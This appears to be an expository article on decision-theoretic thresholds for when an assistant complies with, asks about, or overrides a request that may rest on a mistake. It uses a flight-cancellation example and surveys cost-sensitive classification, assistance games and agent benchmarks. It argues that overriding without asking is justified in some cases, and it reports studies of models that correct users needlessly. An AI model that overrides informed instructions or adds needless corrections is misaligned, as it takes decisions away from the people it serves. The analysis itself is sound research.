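# Comply, Ask or Correct: Decision-Theoretic Models of How an Assistant Should Treat a Request That May Rest on a Mistake

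## The choice facing an assistant that suspects a mistake

People sometimes ask an assistant, human or software, for something because of a false belief, and would ask for something else if they knew the truth. Using decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, the assistant can estimate how likely such a mistake is and how bad each possible error would be, then choose the action that does the least harm on average. This problem has become practical for software now that language models cancel bookings and delete files on people's behalf.

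Suppose someone writes, "Cancel my Tuesday flight, the meeting has moved to Thursday," but the assistant sees that the calendar still lists the meeting on Tuesday. The meeting may have moved without anyone updating the entry, or the writer may have confused it with another meeting and be about to give up a seat they need.

This person is the principal, whose request the assistant is handling and whose interests it serves. The assistant can comply, which means carrying out the request as stated and cancelling the flight. It can ask the principal a question before it acts. Or it can override the request, which means departing from it to do what the principal would have chosen with correct information, in this case keeping the flight.

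If the assistant wrongly cancels the flight, the principal has to buy another seat at a late fare or miss the meeting. That loss, C, is 100. If the assistant wrongly keeps the flight, the principal is annoyed to find it still booked and cancels it a day later, perhaps for a fee. That loss, O, is 10. A question takes a moment to read and answer, so the loss from asking, k, is 1. The units are arbitrary, and only the ratios between the three numbers affect the choice.

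### Expected cost

The expected loss of an action is the average of its possible losses, weighted by their probabilities. We write p for the assistant's probability that the request rests on a false belief and that the principal would not make it without that belief. Estimating p is a hard problem in itself, so for now we assume it is 0.2.

| Response | Request rests on a mistake | Request is sound | Expected cost at p = 0.2 |
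|---|---|---|---|
| Comply (cancel) | 100 | 0 | 0.2 × 100 = 20 |
| Override (keep the flight) | 0 | 10 | 0.8 × 10 = 8 |
| Ask | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Asking is easily the best option, provided that the answer settles the matter. If the assistant cannot reach the principal, it should keep the flight, even though it thinks the request is four times as likely to be sound as mistaken, because a wrong cancellation does ten times as much harm as a wrong refusal. At p = 0.005, the expected loss is 0.5 for cancelling, 1 for asking and 9.95 for keeping the flight, so the assistant should cancel without asking. The values of p at which the best response changes depend only on C, O and k.

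Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, made a similar calculation for question answering. They read 100 questions people had asked chatbots and judged that about 13% took something false for granted. They then scored various methods on mistaken and sound questions, weighting the two scores by 13% and 87%. Methods built to catch false assumptions did catch them, but they also "corrected" true ones, and plain answering came out best overall. A sample of 100 leaves the true share uncertain by several percentage points either way. More important for the flight, they count a missed mistake and a needless correction as equally bad. If a missed mistake counted as 100 and a needless correction as 10, the more suspicious method could come out ahead with the same error rates.

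### False beliefs, ambiguity and unusual wishes

A request that looks wrong may be ambiguous rather than based on a false belief. Suppose the principal has two tickets for Tuesday, one out in the morning and one back at night, and refers to "my Tuesday flight." The principal knows which flight they mean, but the assistant does not. Asking "Which one?" will settle it. Overriding the request makes little sense, because the assistant does not yet know what it would be overriding.

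Or suppose the principal writes only "Cancel my Tuesday flight", knows that the meeting is on Tuesday, and has decided to skip it. The wish is unusual but informed, so the assistant should comply. If a lot is at stake, it may ask once for confirmation, but once the principal confirms, it should cancel the flight. Current systems do correct users needlessly. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts* (2026) describes models that fact-check a user's stated belief when they should just acknowledge it, and warns that this could spoil tasks such as note-taking, where the user wants the assistant to keep track of a statement rather than judge it.

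The usual clarifying question can fail when a principal has a false belief, because the principal is clear about what they want done. If the assistant asks "Shall I cancel the Tuesday flight?", the principal says yes because of the same mistake that led to the request. The assistant does better to check the fact, for example by looking for the organiser's latest email, or to include the fact in the question: "Your calendar still shows the meeting on Tuesday. Has it moved?" The table's figure of 1 for asking assumes that the question always works, which is a much safer assumption for ambiguity than for false belief.

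Language-model agents also react differently to ambiguous requests and to requests that contain a false claim. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested both in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*. In the ambiguous tasks, a user might ask the agent to cancel Sophia Silva's flight reservation when two reservations match the name. An example of a false claim is a user asking the agent to delete a folder and saying it is empty, when the record shows one item inside. The older models that acted reliably when a request had no such problem went ahead with the ambiguous request in 65% of runs if the search tool displayed one reservation and included the second only in a count. They did so in 24% of runs if the tool displayed both. With the false claim, they went ahead about equally often after a count (28%) and a full listing (29%).

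Whether the user had voiced the belief did matter there. After a count, the agents acted in 67% of runs when the request left out the sentence about the record being empty, and in 28% when the request included it. A stated reason gives the assistant something to check, and the principal in the flight example has given one. The two families also differ in wording and subject matter, so the type of mistake may not be the only cause of the contrast between them. The newest models that Zhao and colleagues tried, Claude Opus 5.5 and two from the GPT-6 series, never acted on a false claim, or on an ambiguous request once the tool had counted or listed the second reservation.

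### What research on clarifying questions covers

Most recent work on clarifying questions studies ambiguity or missing information. *LHAW* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks, sorts the situations that call for a question into these two types and has no class for false beliefs. *AM-Bench* (2026) records whether agents ask for missing details such as the goal or output format. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) records whether research agents given vague queries ask a question, state an assumption and carry on, or fail to notice the vagueness.

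Such studies build the assumption into their simulated users. In one test, *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) has a language model play a person who asked an ambiguous question, and instructs it that "you know exactly what you meant". A principal with a false belief also knows what they meant, but lacks a fact about the world. A user simulated in this way has no false belief for a question to reveal.

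The results therefore carry over to false beliefs only in part, because the method of weighing the burden of a question against the harm of an error still applies, but the measured benefit of asking may not. In *Drift-Bench*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offer one of the few direct comparisons between false premises and ambiguous wording. Of the nine earlier clarification benchmarks they list, seven test ambiguous wording and only one includes false premises. They took tasks that models could already solve, damaged the instructions in four ways, including a false premise and an ambiguous expression, and measured how often seven models succeeded with and without permission to ask.

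On operating-system and database tasks, letting agents ask questions raised success by about 15 percentage points on average for ambiguous wording and by about 8 for false premises. With GPT-5.2, the gains were 14 points and less than 1. Even the smaller gain may overstate how much asking helps when the principal really is mistaken, since Bao and colleagues gave their simulated user the original, undamaged intent and let it steer the agent back. On tasks that used outside web services, asking lowered success for every type of damage, partly because agents that switched into conversation then broke the rigid format that the tools required.

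### Choosing help when the goal is hidden

The treatment of assistance as a decision under uncertainty goes back to a framework that Alan Fern and co-workers at Oregon State University introduced in 2007. In its full version, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, imagine a person who picks a goal from a known list and starts working towards it. The assistant sees the state of the world and everything the person does, but not the goal. After each move it updates its probability for every goal. It then scores each action a that it could take in the current state s:

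H(s, a, O) = Σ_g P(g | O) · Q_g(s, a)

Here O is what the assistant has observed so far, P(g | O) is the probability it assigns to goal g, and Q_g(s, a) is the expected cost of taking action a and then the best actions after it, if g is the goal. The assistant picks the action with the lowest score, and doing nothing is always an option. The method is the same as in the flight calculation, but it covers more possibilities.

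Twelve computer-science graduate students tried the system in two small games. In one, they fetched items through a grid of closed doors while the assistant opened the doors it expected them to need, and the number of actions they needed fell by more than half. In the other, a cooking game, it fell by between 54% and 64%, depending on how the program estimated costs. Fern and colleagues barred the cooking assistant from pouring ingredients into the bowl because pouring is irreversible. They added this limit themselves rather than deriving it from the scoring rule.

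The rule scores actions as though all doubt about the goal will vanish after the next step, so it gives no value to finding anything out and can never favour asking a question. Fern and colleagues partly repaired this by letting the program search a few moves ahead. Fern and Tadepalli (2010), in *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*, name asking as one strategy, alongside helping with the most likely goal or with many goals at once, but the model they analyse covers unobtrusive help to a competent person. They deferred work on people who see only part of the situation or act irrationally. The 2014 paper also suggests future work on users who overlook an important detail, as the principal with the Tuesday flight may have done.

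### The assistance game

Fern's model treats the person as part of the environment. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) makes the person a second player. In this model, called an assistance game, both players receive the same payoff, but only the person can see θ, a parameter that describes the person's aims. The payoff depends on θ, the state of the world s, and what each player does. Because the payoff is shared, the assistant gains by learning θ and the person gains by revealing it. Teaching and asking can therefore emerge as good strategies without a designer rewarding either.

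For years researchers solved only toy versions of the problem, with around ten possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help build houses in the video game Minecraft, with more than 10^400 possible goals. The assistant significantly reduced the number of actions that human players needed.

In its original form, however, the game cannot represent the flight mistake. Both players observe s at every step, and s includes the date of the meeting, so the principal cannot be wrong about it. An assistant that reasoned strictly within this model would have to explain the cancellation through θ, and would conclude that the principal cares less about the meeting than it had thought. It would misinterpret every false belief as an unusual preference. Recent theory often assumes that the person is certain of at least one thing. In both *Corrigible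 Assistance in One Round* (2026) and *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), the person has private knowledge of the objective and the assistant must learn it.

Other versions relax the assumption that both players can fully observe the world. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) uses a game in which each player receives their own partial observations, so a principal can believe an event is on Thursday while the assistant sees it on the calendar for Tuesday. Gori, Nioche and colleagues (2026), in *A decision-theoretic representation of assistive interfaces*, also allow both sides to be uncertain. They point out that the general problem is too hard to compute and that every workable method must add restrictions.

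### Judging an override

All of these models measure success by the person's payoff. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that sees someone reach for a cup every morning. The robot should learn that the person wants coffee, but should not come to want coffee itself. By the same reasoning, an override should match what the person would have chosen, given their own aims, if they had known the relevant fact. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a set of tests of whether assistants support human agency, is based on a similar idea, that an assistant should normally follow instructions closely but a misinformed user may be acting against their own goals.

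The standard is what the principal would have wanted when they wrote, which is narrower than what would be best. An assistant that keeps the flight because it thinks the principal ought to attend more meetings has not met this standard, whatever the calendar shows. If a storm grounds the plane on Tuesday, keeping the seat may still have been the right decision.

A false belief is not enough to justify an override either, because the principal might have made the same request anyway. Say the assistant thinks there is a 25% chance that the meeting is still on Tuesday, and an 80% chance that the principal would want to fly on learning this. Then p is 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2, the figure in the table. There is also a 5% chance that the principal is wrong about the meeting but would still rather stay at home, in which case the correct action is to cancel.

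## The thresholds between complying, asking and overriding

At p = 0.2 the assistant should ask about the flight, and at p = 0.005 it should cancel without asking. A few lines of algebra show where the best response changes. Suppose first that the assistant cannot reach the principal, so it must either cancel the flight or keep it. As in the earlier calculation, complying costs pC on average and overriding costs (1 − p)O. Overriding is better when

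(1 − p)O < pC, that is, when p > O / (C + O).

With C = 100 and O = 10, the threshold is 10/110, or about 9.1%. The assistant should cancel if it thinks a mistake is less likely than that, and otherwise keep the flight.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives the same kind of threshold for programs that sort cases into two classes when one error is worse than the other. He points out that such a program should sometimes act on the less likely possibility. A bank may be right to block a large card payment that is probably legitimate, just as the assistant may be right to keep the flight even when the request is probably sound. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50% and the assistant acts on the more likely possibility.

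The formula assigns no cost to the right action, although cancelling a flight and keeping it both always cost something. This simplification is harmless as long as C and O measure how much worse the wrong action is than the right one in the same situation. Elkan warns that people easily measure costs from different starting points. If a cancelled ticket brings a refund of 30 and a replacement seat costs 130, a mistaken cancellation leaves the user 100 worse off than keeping the ticket, so C is 100 rather than 130.

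### Adding a question

Now let the assistant put a question to the principal at cost k, and assume that the answer always reveals the truth. The assistant then takes the right action, so asking costs k whether or not the request was sound. Complying beats asking when pC < k, and overriding beats asking when (1 − p)O < k. Solving each for p gives the rule:

- comply if p < k/C
- override if p > 1 − k/O
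- ask if p lies in between.

In the flight example, k/C is 1/100 and k/O is 1/10, so the assistant should comply when the probability of a mistake is below 1%, override when it is above 90%, and ask when it is in between.

These figures are easier to check over a hundred similar requests. If one rests on a mistake, cancelling every time gives up one needed seat, a loss of 100. Asking every time also loses 100, at 1 per question, so the two policies are equal. If ninety rest on a mistake, keeping every flight annoys the ten people whose requests were sound. At 10 each, that is also a loss of 100, the same as asking every time.

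At most values of p where asking is best, an assistant that could not ask should override. Such an assistant should keep the flight whenever p is above 9.1%, but one that can ask should keep it without asking only when p is above 90%. At p = 60%, the assistant should still ask, even though it thinks the principal is probably wrong. When asking is little trouble and the answers are reliable, overriding without asking is best only over a narrow range of p.

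A more expensive question narrows the range from both ends, and at some price the range disappears. For any value of p to favour asking, k/C must be smaller than 1 − k/O. Rearranging gives

k < CO / (C + O).

For the flight, this limit is 1,000/110, or about 9.1. (It has the same digits as the 9.1% threshold only because C happens to be 100.)

The limit is the value of information, the expected gain in the final decision from learning the truth first, before subtracting the loss from asking. Without a question, the assistant picks the better of the two actions, so its expected loss is the smaller of pC and (1 − p)O. A perfect answer removes that loss entirely. At p = 0.2 the value of information is 8, so a question that adds a loss of 1 leaves a net gain of 7. The value rises with p up to the 9.1% threshold, where the assistant has most to lose from guessing, and then falls. Its peak is CO/(C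 + O), and a question that adds a loss greater than the peak is not worth asking at any p. The peak is always lower than the smaller of C and O, so however disastrous a wrong cancellation would be, the assistant should never ask a question that bothers the principal as much as finding the flight still booked.

### Changing the costs

The table changes one cost at a time and leaves the other two at their values in the flight example.

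| Case | C | O | k | Comply below | Override above | Threshold if it cannot ask | Highest k worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight example | 100 | 10 | 1 | 1% | 90% | 9.1% | 9.1 |
| Wrong cancellation costs more | 1,000 | 10 | 1 | 0.1% | 90% | 1.0% | 9.9 |
| Wrong cancellation costs less | 20 | 10 | 1 | 5% | 90% | 33.3% | 6.7 |
| Wrongly keeping the flight costs more | 100 | 50 | 1 | 1% | 98% | 33.3% | 33.3 |
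| Wrongly keeping the flight costs less | 100 | 2 | 1 | 1% | 50% | 2.0% | 2.0 |
| Question costs more | 100 | 10 | 5 | 5% | 50% | 9.1% | 9.1 |
| Question costs too much | 100 | 10 | 10 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% | 9.1 |

When the assistant can ask, C affects only the point at which it stops complying, and O affects only the point at which it starts overriding. Making a wrong cancellation ten times as bad therefore makes the assistant ask more often but not override more often. If the assistant cannot ask, the same change lowers the threshold for overriding from 9.1% to 1.0%. How readily an assistant should override in a high-stakes case therefore depends heavily on whether it can reach the principal.

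*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) reports the same pattern in a program that decides whether a robot controlled by a language model should execute an instruction, ask about it or refuse it. With a higher penalty for executing unsafe instructions, the program asked about instructions it would otherwise have executed, and its refusals did not change.

Derner also lets the loss from asking depend on whether the request rests on a mistake, using formulas from a branch of decision theory called three-way decisions. This suits the flight example, because a principal may find the question tiresome if they were right but be glad of it if they were wrong. Let the loss from asking be k₀ if the request is sound and k₁ if it rests on a mistake. The assistant should comply when p is below k₀/(k₀ + C − k₁) and override when p is above (O − k₀)/(O − k₀ + k₁). With k₀ = 2 and k₁ = 0.5, the thresholds are about 2%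 and 94%. If people do not mind at all being asked when they are wrong, k₁ is 0 and the upper threshold reaches 100%, so an assistant that can ask should never override without asking.

To test the approach, Derner ran three small language models, each with and without a short reasoning step, on written instructions for household robots. The program estimated how likely each instruction was to be clear, ambiguous, impossible or unsafe, then chose the action with the lowest expected loss. Its average loss per instruction was 0.28. Three alternatives averaged between 0.57 and 0.83, including a prompt that gave the model the full table of losses and asked for the action with the lowest loss. For these models, calculating the decision in separate code worked better than describing the losses and letting the model choose.

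The comparison favours the program somewhat, since Derner fitted it on 432 labelled household instructions and the prompted models had no such examples. With new robots and on an outside set of instructions, the program did significantly better than the prompted models in 19 of 36 comparisons and never significantly worse. The experiment shows that an assistant can run on thresholds derived from the loss assigned to each outcome. It has little bearing on how well an assistant would detect a false belief, because the program's refusals concern instructions that are unsafe or impossible.

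### LookOut and the offer of unrequested help

The best-known version of this analysis for an everyday assistant is Horvitz's (1999) *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, which describes LookOut, a program that worked alongside Microsoft's email and calendar software. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to check the calendar or schedule an appointment. It could then do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar and fill in a draft appointment for them to check. Horvitz trained the first version on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling, and the program kept learning from each user's actions.

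Horvitz works with utilities, which measure how good an outcome is, instead of costs. Let G mean that the user has the goal of scheduling something, A that the program acts, and ¬ "not". There are four outcomes: wanted action, u(A,G); unwanted action, u(A,¬G); inaction when the user wanted help, u(¬A,G); and inaction when they did not, u(¬A,¬G). If P is the probability of G, the expected utility of acting is

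P · u(A,G) + (1 − P) · u(A,¬G).

On a graph with P along the bottom, this is a straight line from u(A,¬G) on the left to u(A,G) on the right. Doing nothing gives a second line, from u(¬A,¬G) to u(¬A,G). Inaction is better on the left, where the user probably wants nothing, and action is better on the right. Setting the two expressions equal gives the crossing point:

P* = [u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G)] / ([u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G)] + [u(A,G) − u(¬A,G)]).

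The bracketed term in the numerator is the harm done by acting when the user did not want it, and the other bracketed term is the harm done by failing to act when they did. Like O/(C + O), the formula divides the harm from one error by the sum of the harms from both.

Opening a dialog adds a third line, from u(D,¬G) to u(D,G). This line starts above the line for acting because an unwanted question usually bothers people less than an unwanted action. It ends below the line for acting because a question before a wanted action is a small nuisance. LookOut should ask where the dialog line is the highest of the three. The ends of that range are the thresholds between inaction and dialog and between dialog and action.

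The utilities can change from moment to moment. Horvitz notes that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is absorbed in another task, which raises the threshold for acting. A larger screen lowers the threshold because the calendar window gets in the way less. The threshold also falls when the user is in a hurry, because failing to help then does more harm.

LookOut came with default utilities, but users could enter their own, or skip the utilities and set the two thresholds directly. Horvitz observes that thresholds set directly still imply a set of utilities, whether or not the user has thought about them. In the flight example, a principal who picks 1% and 90% treats a wrong cancellation as being as bad as 100 questions and a wrong refusal as being as bad as 10. With thresholds of 5% and 50%, those figures would be 20 questions and 2. A designer could show people these implied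 utilities and let them check whether they agree.

The important difference between LookOut and the flight example is what the user has asked for. A LookOut user has only opened an email, so the program does nothing by default, and if that is a mistake, the user can click its icon. The principal in the flight example has given an instruction, so the default is to comply. Doing nothing would keep the flight booked, which amounts to overriding the instruction.

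This difference does not change the algebra. If G means that the principal would still want to cancel knowing the facts, then P is 1 − p. Under Horvitz's thresholds, the program then cancels when P is above 99%, asks when it is between 10% and 99%, and does nothing when it is below 10%. These match the thresholds of 1% and 90% for p. The request affects the result by making G much more probable, and through the annoyance included in O. Anyone who thinks that going against an instruction is bad in itself has to add a separate penalty for it.

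*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) applies Horvitz's comparison to language-model agents and adds an option between asking and acting, in which the agent offers information, a suggestion or a draft that the user can reject. In the flight example, the assistant could fill in the cancellation form and leave it for the principal to submit, with a note about the calendar entry. The principal still makes the decision, but this may take less effort than answering a plain question because the form is already filled in.

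### The reject option and the medical test

Long before LookOut, engineers working on pattern recognition faced a similar problem: a program that reads handwritten characters can guess at an unclear one or set it aside for a person. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, gave the best rule for setting cases aside, now known as Chow's rule. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states it for two classes, with a loss of 1 for an error and c for a rejection. The program should choose the first class if the first class's probability is above 1 − c, choose the second if that probability is below c, and reject the case in between. Setting C = O = 1 and k = c in the assistant's thresholds gives this rule.

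The limit on k, the loss from asking, also carries over. With C = O = 1, CO/(C + O) is one half, and Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) state in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* that the loss from rejecting must be below 0.5 for rejection to be useful, because random guessing has an average loss of 0.5. For any number of classes and any losses, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) show in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that a classifier should reject when every label has an expected loss above the loss from rejecting. For the assistant, this means asking when both pC and (1 − p)O exceed k.

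The program therefore seldom needs an exact probability. With c = 0.2, it makes the same choice at 88% as at 96%, since both are above 80%. The assistant with the flight should ask at 5%, 30% and 80%. Precision matters near the thresholds, where an error in one direction can be much worse than an error in the other. If p is really 0.5% and the assistant estimates 5%, it asks a needless question and its expected loss is 0.5 higher than necessary. If p is really 5% and it estimates 0.5%, it cancels with an expected loss of 5, when asking would have lost only 1.

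When Chow's program rejects a case, it passes the case on and does nothing further, whereas an assistant that asks a question must still act after receiving the answer. The formulas agree only because acting on a perfect answer adds no further loss.

Medical testing is a closer parallel, because a doctor who orders a test also acts on the result. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds for the probability of a disease. The doctor should withhold treatment if the probability is below the lower threshold, treat without further tests if it is above the upper one, and test first if it is between them.

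Bisoffi, Tinto and colleagues (2013), in *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, calculated these thresholds for clinics in rural Burkina Faso, where a rapid malaria test cost €0.71 and official guidance called for a test in every case. They also calculated a "maximal test cost", the price at which the two thresholds meet and testing stops being worthwhile, which plays the same role as CO/(C + O). For feverish children under five, it was €0.85 in the dry season, so testing was worthwhile only if the probability of malaria was between 1.0% and 2.8%. Malaria caused 3.2% of these fevers, just above that range, so the best course was to treat without testing. In the rainy season, the maximal cost fell to €0.44, less than the price of the test, and the probability of malaria rose to 63%, so treating without testing was again the best course.

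These results depend on the monetary value placed on preventing a death, which people disagree about. Bisoffi and colleagues used €3,150, the upper end of a range that starts at €525. At the lower end, the probability needed to justify treating a child if no test were available rises from 1.1% to 5.4%. The dry-season probability is 3.2%, so the recommendation for that season would change from treating to not treating.

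### What the derivation assumes

The three-way rule supposes that only one fact is in doubt. If the assistant is also unsure which of two Tuesday flights the principal means, there are more than two states of the world, and a single probability no longer describes them. The method still works, as Derner's four conditions show. With the costs in that study, the robot should execute an instruction only if

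P(clear) > 5 · P(ambiguous) + 2 · P(impossible) + 18 · P(unsafe).

Each number is the extra loss from executing instead of asking in that condition, relative to the loss from needlessly asking about a clear instruction. Overriding gets harder as more facts are in doubt, because the assistant has to choose what to do instead. For example, if the meeting may have moved to Wednesday, the right action is to change the Tuesday flight rather than cancel or keep it.

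The rule also assumes that the losses from errors and rejections are known and fixed, and makes no allowance for errors that the principal can later undo. Franc and colleagues point out that the loss from a rejection is hard to specify when it is in different units from the loss from an error, as with annoyance and money. They analyse two alternatives. A designer can set the highest acceptable average loss on the cases the program decides alone and let it decide as many as possible within that limit, or fix the share of cases it must decide alone and minimise the loss on those. Both lead to the same form of rule as Chow's, with a threshold on expected loss. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) takes a related approach for two classes, limiting the rejection rate in each class separately. For an assistant, "ask about no more than one request in twenty"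 is probably easier to agree on than a value for k, but such a limit doesn't account for how much is at stake in a particular request.

The cost of asking, k, is rarely constant. In the model of *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), an agent incurs a cost for the person's answer and for every period it spends waiting, and it can also search for the answer itself. The best policy is to search until a certain number of attempts have failed, then ask. Suppose the person takes four hours to reply on average, and each hour's delay costs 0.5. A question that costs 1 to read and answer then costs 3 in total, and the thresholds in the flight example move from 1% and 90% to 3% and 70%. If searching the mailbox costs 0.2 and settles the matter half the time, it avoids an average of 1.5 in asking costs, so the assistant should search first.

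The assistant also needs a reliable estimate of p. Hendrickx and colleagues advise against using Chow's rule when a program has estimated its probabilities from data, which is nearly always the case, and prefer thresholds based on the program's observed error rates. A threshold as low as 1% requires an especially precise estimate. A common way to get a probability from a language model is to ask it the same question ten times and count the answers, but ten identical answers do not distinguish a 1% chance of a mistake from a 5% chance. In Derner's tests, a program that relied only on such counts executed none of the clear instructions with two of the six model set-ups.

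Finally, the principal's answer must be truthful and informed. If the false belief behind the request can also affect the answer, the expected loss from asking is k plus the expected loss from any mistakes the answer leaves uncorrected.

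## The value of asking someone who may be mistaken

The 1% and 90% thresholds for the flight depend on the principal always answering correctly, but a mistaken principal may well confirm the request. The assistant therefore needs a way to value an answer that may be wrong.

The standard definition of the value of information comes from a 1961 book by Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer and a 1966 paper by Ronald Howard. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply it to language-model agents in this form:

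value of a question = Σ_y P(y) · V(y) − V(now)

Here y is a possible answer and P(y) is the probability the agent assigns to it before asking. V(y) is the expected utility of the best action after hearing y, and V(now) is the expected utility of the best action without asking. The flight example uses losses instead of utilities, so the value of a question there is the expected loss of the best action without asking, minus the average expected loss of the best action after hearing the answer.

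### Why a free answer cannot hurt on average

If asking adds no loss of its own, getting an answer never raises the expected loss of an assistant that updates its beliefs correctly and then takes the best action. Suppose that keeping the flight is the best action now. The assistant can still keep the flight after any answer, so the action it then chooses is expected to be at least as good as keeping the flight.

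The assistant's probabilities after each possible answer, weighted by how likely it thinks each answer is, must average to its present probability. If it sees a 10% chance of an answer that would raise p from 20% to 100%, the other answer must lower p to 11.1%, since 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 11.1% = 20%. Keeping the flight regardless of the answer therefore has the same expected loss as keeping it now. Choosing the best action after each answer does at least as well, so the value of the question cannot be negative.

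A question has positive value only if some answer the principal might give would make a different action better. If keeping the flight is best after every possible answer, the value of asking is zero, because the assistant keeps the flight whether or not it asks.

This result is usually named after the statistician I. J. Good, who published a proof in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds an earlier version of the argument in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. Frank Ramsey sketched another in an unpublished note in the 1920s.

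Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the conclusion "clearly false" as a general claim, and the proof depends on several assumptions. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, spells out two of them. The agent must be sure that it will update correctly and then choose the best action, and the inquiry must not change the facts or the available actions. Skyrms illustrates the second with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello, who has to keep a match dry, uses it up by lighting it to check. An assistant would break the same assumption if the free cancellation period ended while it waited for a reply.

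Skyrms shows that the result still holds when an answer such as "I think so" shifts the agent's probabilities without settling the question, provided the agent expects the shift to be genuine learning.

*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) notes that the guarantee can also fail when an agent's actions affect how likely the different states of the world are. For example, if an assistant is known to double-check everything, its principal might write requests less carefully, which would raise p.

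### An answer based on the same false belief

Let q be the probability that asking reveals a mistake if there is one, and assume for now that a principal who is right always confirms the request. A "no" then means there was a mistake, but a "yes" may come from a principal who is right or from one who is still mistaken.

Of a hundred requests like the flight cancellation, with p = 0.2, twenty rest on a mistake and eighty are sound. If the assistant does not ask, the best policy is still to keep every flight, which has an expected loss of 8 per request.

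Now suppose the assistant asks "Are you sure you want to cancel?", and this reveals half of the mistakes, so q = 0.5. Ten of the twenty mistaken principals say no. The other ten say yes, along with the eighty who are right. Of the ninety who say yes, ten are mistaken, or 11.1%. This is still above the 9.1% threshold for overriding, so the assistant should keep the flight after a "yes", just as it should after a "no". Because the answer doesn't change what the assistant should do, the question is worth 0 before subtracting its cost and −1 after.

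Suppose the assistant instead writes, "Your calendar still shows the meeting on Tuesday. Cancel anyway?", and this reveals nine in ten mistakes. Eighteen of the mistaken principals now say no, and only two of the 82 who say yes are mistaken, or 2.4%, so the assistant can safely cancel after a "yes". It loses 100 on each of the two remaining mistakes, or 2 per request. The question reduces the expected loss from 8 to 2, so it is worth 6, or 5 after subtracting the 1 lost by asking.

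The break-even point lies between these two cases. Cancelling after a "yes" has an expected loss of 20(1 − q) per request, averaged over both answers. This is less than 8 if q is above 0.6, so a "yes" affects the decision only above that value. Asking also adds a loss of 1, so it is worthwhile only if 20(1 − q) is less than 7, which requires q to be above 0.65.

For any costs, asking is best when p lies between

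k / (qC) and (O − k) / (O + (1 − q)C).

With q = 1, these are the thresholds k/C and 1 − k/O for a perfect answer. The table applies them to the flight.

| q | Chance of a mistake after "yes" (p = 0.2) | Best action after "yes" (p = 0.2) | Value of the question (p = 0.2) | Range of p where asking is best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11.1% | Keep | 0 | 2% to 15% |
| 0.65 | 8.0% | Cancel | 1 | 1.5% to 20% |
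| 0.8 | 4.8% | Cancel | 4 | 1.3% to 30% |
| 0.9 | 2.4% | Cancel | 6 | 1.1% to 45% |
| 1 | 0% | Cancel | 8 | 1% to 90% |

The upper end of the range is very sensitive to q. If the question misses one mistake in ten (q = 0.9), the point at which the assistant should override without asking falls from 90% to 45%. At p = 60%, the assistant should ask if the answer would be perfectly reliable, but at q = 0.9 it should keep the flight without asking, because even a "yes" would leave a 13% chance of a mistake.

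The lower end of the range hardly moves, so "Are you sure?" can still be useful when the assistant is only slightly suspicious. At p = 5%, the assistant would cancel if it could not ask. Asking prevents half of the mistaken cancellations, which is worth 2.5. Only a "no" would change what the assistant does in this case, and a "no" is reliable. At p = 20%, the assistant would keep the flight if it could not ask, so only a "yes" could change its action, but a mistaken principal might also say "yes". If q is below 0.11, the question is not worth asking at any p.

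The values 0.5 and 0.9 are illustrative, and q will vary with the principal, the wording and the type of mistake. The assumption that a principal who is right always confirms matters less here. If 5% of these principals misread the better question and say no, the assistant wrongly keeps four flights in every hundred requests, which lowers the value of the question from 6 to 5.6.

### Putting the evidence in the question

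Asking "Are you sure?" may lead the principal to reread the request and notice a mistake, but it gives them no new information. It is better for the assistant to include the evidence that made it suspicious. A "yes" then means the principal still wants to cancel after hearing about the calendar entry.

A mistaken principal would probably answer a good question differently from a principal who is right. If the assistant only asks about the disputed fact, such as "What day is the meeting?", the principal will answer "Thursday" whether or not they are mistaken. "Who told you it had moved?" is more promising, because a principal who has confused two meetings may realise this when they try to remember.

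Better wording can justify some extra effort from the principal. If the longer question takes twice as long to read and answer, the effort it requires rises to 2 and its net value is still 4. The same reasoning applies to a prepared cancellation that the principal has to submit, because it is effectively a question.

### Obeying the answer

In the flight example with q = 0.5, asking for confirmation and then doing whatever the principal says is worse than keeping the flight without asking. The assistant cancels after every "yes", including the ten from mistaken principals, which gives an expected loss of 10 per request. Asking adds 1, for a total of 11, compared with 8 for not asking. If the assistant instead ignored the reply, it would have to explain why it had asked and then ignored the answer, since many people would expect it to do what the principal said. It is therefore often better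 not to ask a weak question.

This is consistent with Good's result, because an assistant that always obeys is not choosing the best action after each answer. Iqbal and Rainforth (2026), in *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers*, study this problem for scientists whose results will go to someone, such as a regulator, who follows a fixed decision rule. They split the expected loss into the loss that would remain even with the best use of the data and the extra loss due to the rule. In the flight example these are 8 and 2, which add up to the 10 that the assistant loses by always obeying.

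Iqbal and Rainforth also show that, for rules that depend only on the updated probabilities, more information never hurts if and only if the rule's expected loss is concave in those probabilities. This means that a straight line between any two points on the loss curve never rises above the curve. A rule that uses the wrong threshold can fail this condition even if the assistant updates its beliefs perfectly.

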